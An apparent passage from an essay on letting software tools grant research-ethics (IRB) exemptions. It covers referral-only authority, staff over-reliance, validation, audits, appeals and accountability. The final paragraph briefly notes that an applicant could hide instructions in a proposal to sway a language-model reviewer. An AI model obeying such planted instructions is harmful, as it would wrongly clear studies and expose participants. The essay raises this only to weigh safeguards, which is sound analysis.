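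Some people also value the conversation that a human review makes possible. In *Changes to common rule would change exemptions*, a research-ethics professional named Stockdale describes telling researchers that they are exempt and then discussing what consent process would be reasonable anyway. Stockdale feared that researchers using a web tool would get their answer and "then go away". Participants can therefore lose the benefit of that discussion even when the exemption is correct. The loss is probably small for most anonymous surveys, and an office could offer the conversation to anyone who wanted it, but the researcher planning the drug trial needs it much more.

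These arguments are strong against letting a tool approve the trial but weak against letting a form exempt the anonymous survey. The principle that humans must always decide is too broad, unless writing the rules and being able to withdraw the tool count as deciding.

### Power in one direction

A university could give a tool limited authority by letting it send a study to a higher level of review but not clear one. If the tool flagged the nurses' survey because it asked for names, an IRB member would have to give it a limited review. If the tool flagged nothing, staff would review the survey as usual.

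The attraction is that a false alarm takes up time, while a missed problem leaves participants no worse off than before, but only if staff stay as careful as they were. Suppose 50 of the studies an office receives in a year have a problem that needs fuller review. Staff working alone would find 80% of these problems. A tool finds 60%, and every study it refers gets a review that catches the problem. Assume also that the problems the tool misses are no harder for staff to find than the others.

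| Arrangement | Problems missed, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Staff alone | 10 |
| Tool refers, and staff check the rest as carefully as before | 4 |
| Tool refers, and staff wave the rest through | 20 |

If staff treat the absence of a flag as clearance, the tool in practice has the power to decide, which it was never supposed to have, and the office misses twice as many problems as it did without the tool. The experiments on over-reliance suggest that telling staff to stay alert won't prevent this, so the office would need safeguards such as planted errors.

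Referral can also delay researchers. At Michigan, expedited review takes two to four weeks, so an unnecessary referral could extend a wait from a few days to a month. These delays may affect some studies more than others. UC Irvine and UC Merced both send studies that recruit undocumented people to human review, which makes sense because exposure could be disastrous for participants. But if a tool referred every study that mentioned such a group, researchers in a hurry might avoid studying it. An IRB member should be able to return a wrongly referred study to the faster process within a day or two.

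Under existing rules, a single IRB member can approve a study in expedited review but can't disapprove it, which protects researchers from rejection by one person. Utah's algorithm likewise can exempt a study or send it to human review, but can't reject it. No tool should be able to reject a study, because the researcher would have no committee to argue with.

For the drug trial, a tool could instead have the limited power to make the board respond. If it found an old report of liver damage, the board could not vote until someone had read the report and recorded in the minutes why the trial should or shouldn't go ahead. The tool would have no veto, so a false alarm would take the board some time but wouldn't stop the trial. In the Johns Hopkins case, where members' written questions never reached the researcher, such a rule might have helped more than another opinion. The board would need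 to limit how many objections a tool could raise, or members would soon answer them with stock phrases.

### Conditions for a tool that decides

If a university lets a tool clear studies, it should start with a narrow class of studies for which the result follows from a few facts the researcher knows. The questions should be like "Do you record names?" rather than "Are the risks reasonable?"

Some questions that look factual are less suitable for a tool to decide than they seem. The University of Vermont's *Self-Determination of Research Not Involving Human Subjects* tool can issue a final determination that a project doesn't involve human subjects, but misunderstandings of that definition and of "research" held up 120 studies in the pilot. *Modernizing the Institutional Review Board Process for Implementation Science* warns that checklists for separating research from quality improvement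 rely on subjective categories, so a project that passes the checklist may still fail IRB review. If the hospital both fixed its rota and published what it learned from the nurses, a form might not classify the project reliably.

The university should then validate the tool on its own studies, as many commenters asked in 2015, and count wrong clearances separately from unnecessary referrals. This takes many cases. Even if a tool cleared 300 studies and independent reviewers found every clearance correct, the true rate of wrong clearances could still plausibly be as high as 1%. The wizard fully processed only 264 studies in the whole pilot. Neither Utah nor Michigan gives researchers an error rate when it explains its system.

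Audits need to continue after launch, because researchers may learn which answers bring an exemption. An auditor should compare the answers with the questionnaire and consent script, and check what the researcher did next. If 10 of the 500 studies a tool exempts each year should not have been exempted, an audit of 50 has about a one in three chance of missing all 10. A university could improve the odds of finding them by adding studies that seem riskier, such as those in which the researcher changed an answer just before the tool cleared the study.

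Both researchers and participants need a way to challenge the result. Researchers at Utah can ask for a human reviewer from the start. Participants have less protection, because they may not know that software exempted the study, and at Utah no reviewer will have read the consent script. The nurses' information sheet should therefore name someone in the IRB office they can call, and that person should be able to pause the survey for human review.

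Finally, one named official should be accountable for the tool and have the power to switch it off. Universities now place much of this responsibility on researchers. Michigan makes the study team responsible for accuracy, and UC Irvine requires lead researchers to assure it that they will follow its policies. Researchers should answer for the facts they supply, but if a researcher answers every question truthfully and the form wrongly exempts her survey, the fault lies in the form. The official should have to approve each change to the form's questions, find the earlier studies that a faulty question affected, and explain to any nurse who was harmed why the university let the form decide.

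A fixed form can meet these conditions more easily than a language model. The same answers always give the same result, and an auditor can read every rule. A language model might interpret the same survey differently on two runs, and an applicant could hide instructions in the proposal to influence it. For now, it is safer to let the form clear the simplest studies and to limit the language model to reading the attachments and sending studies to a person.
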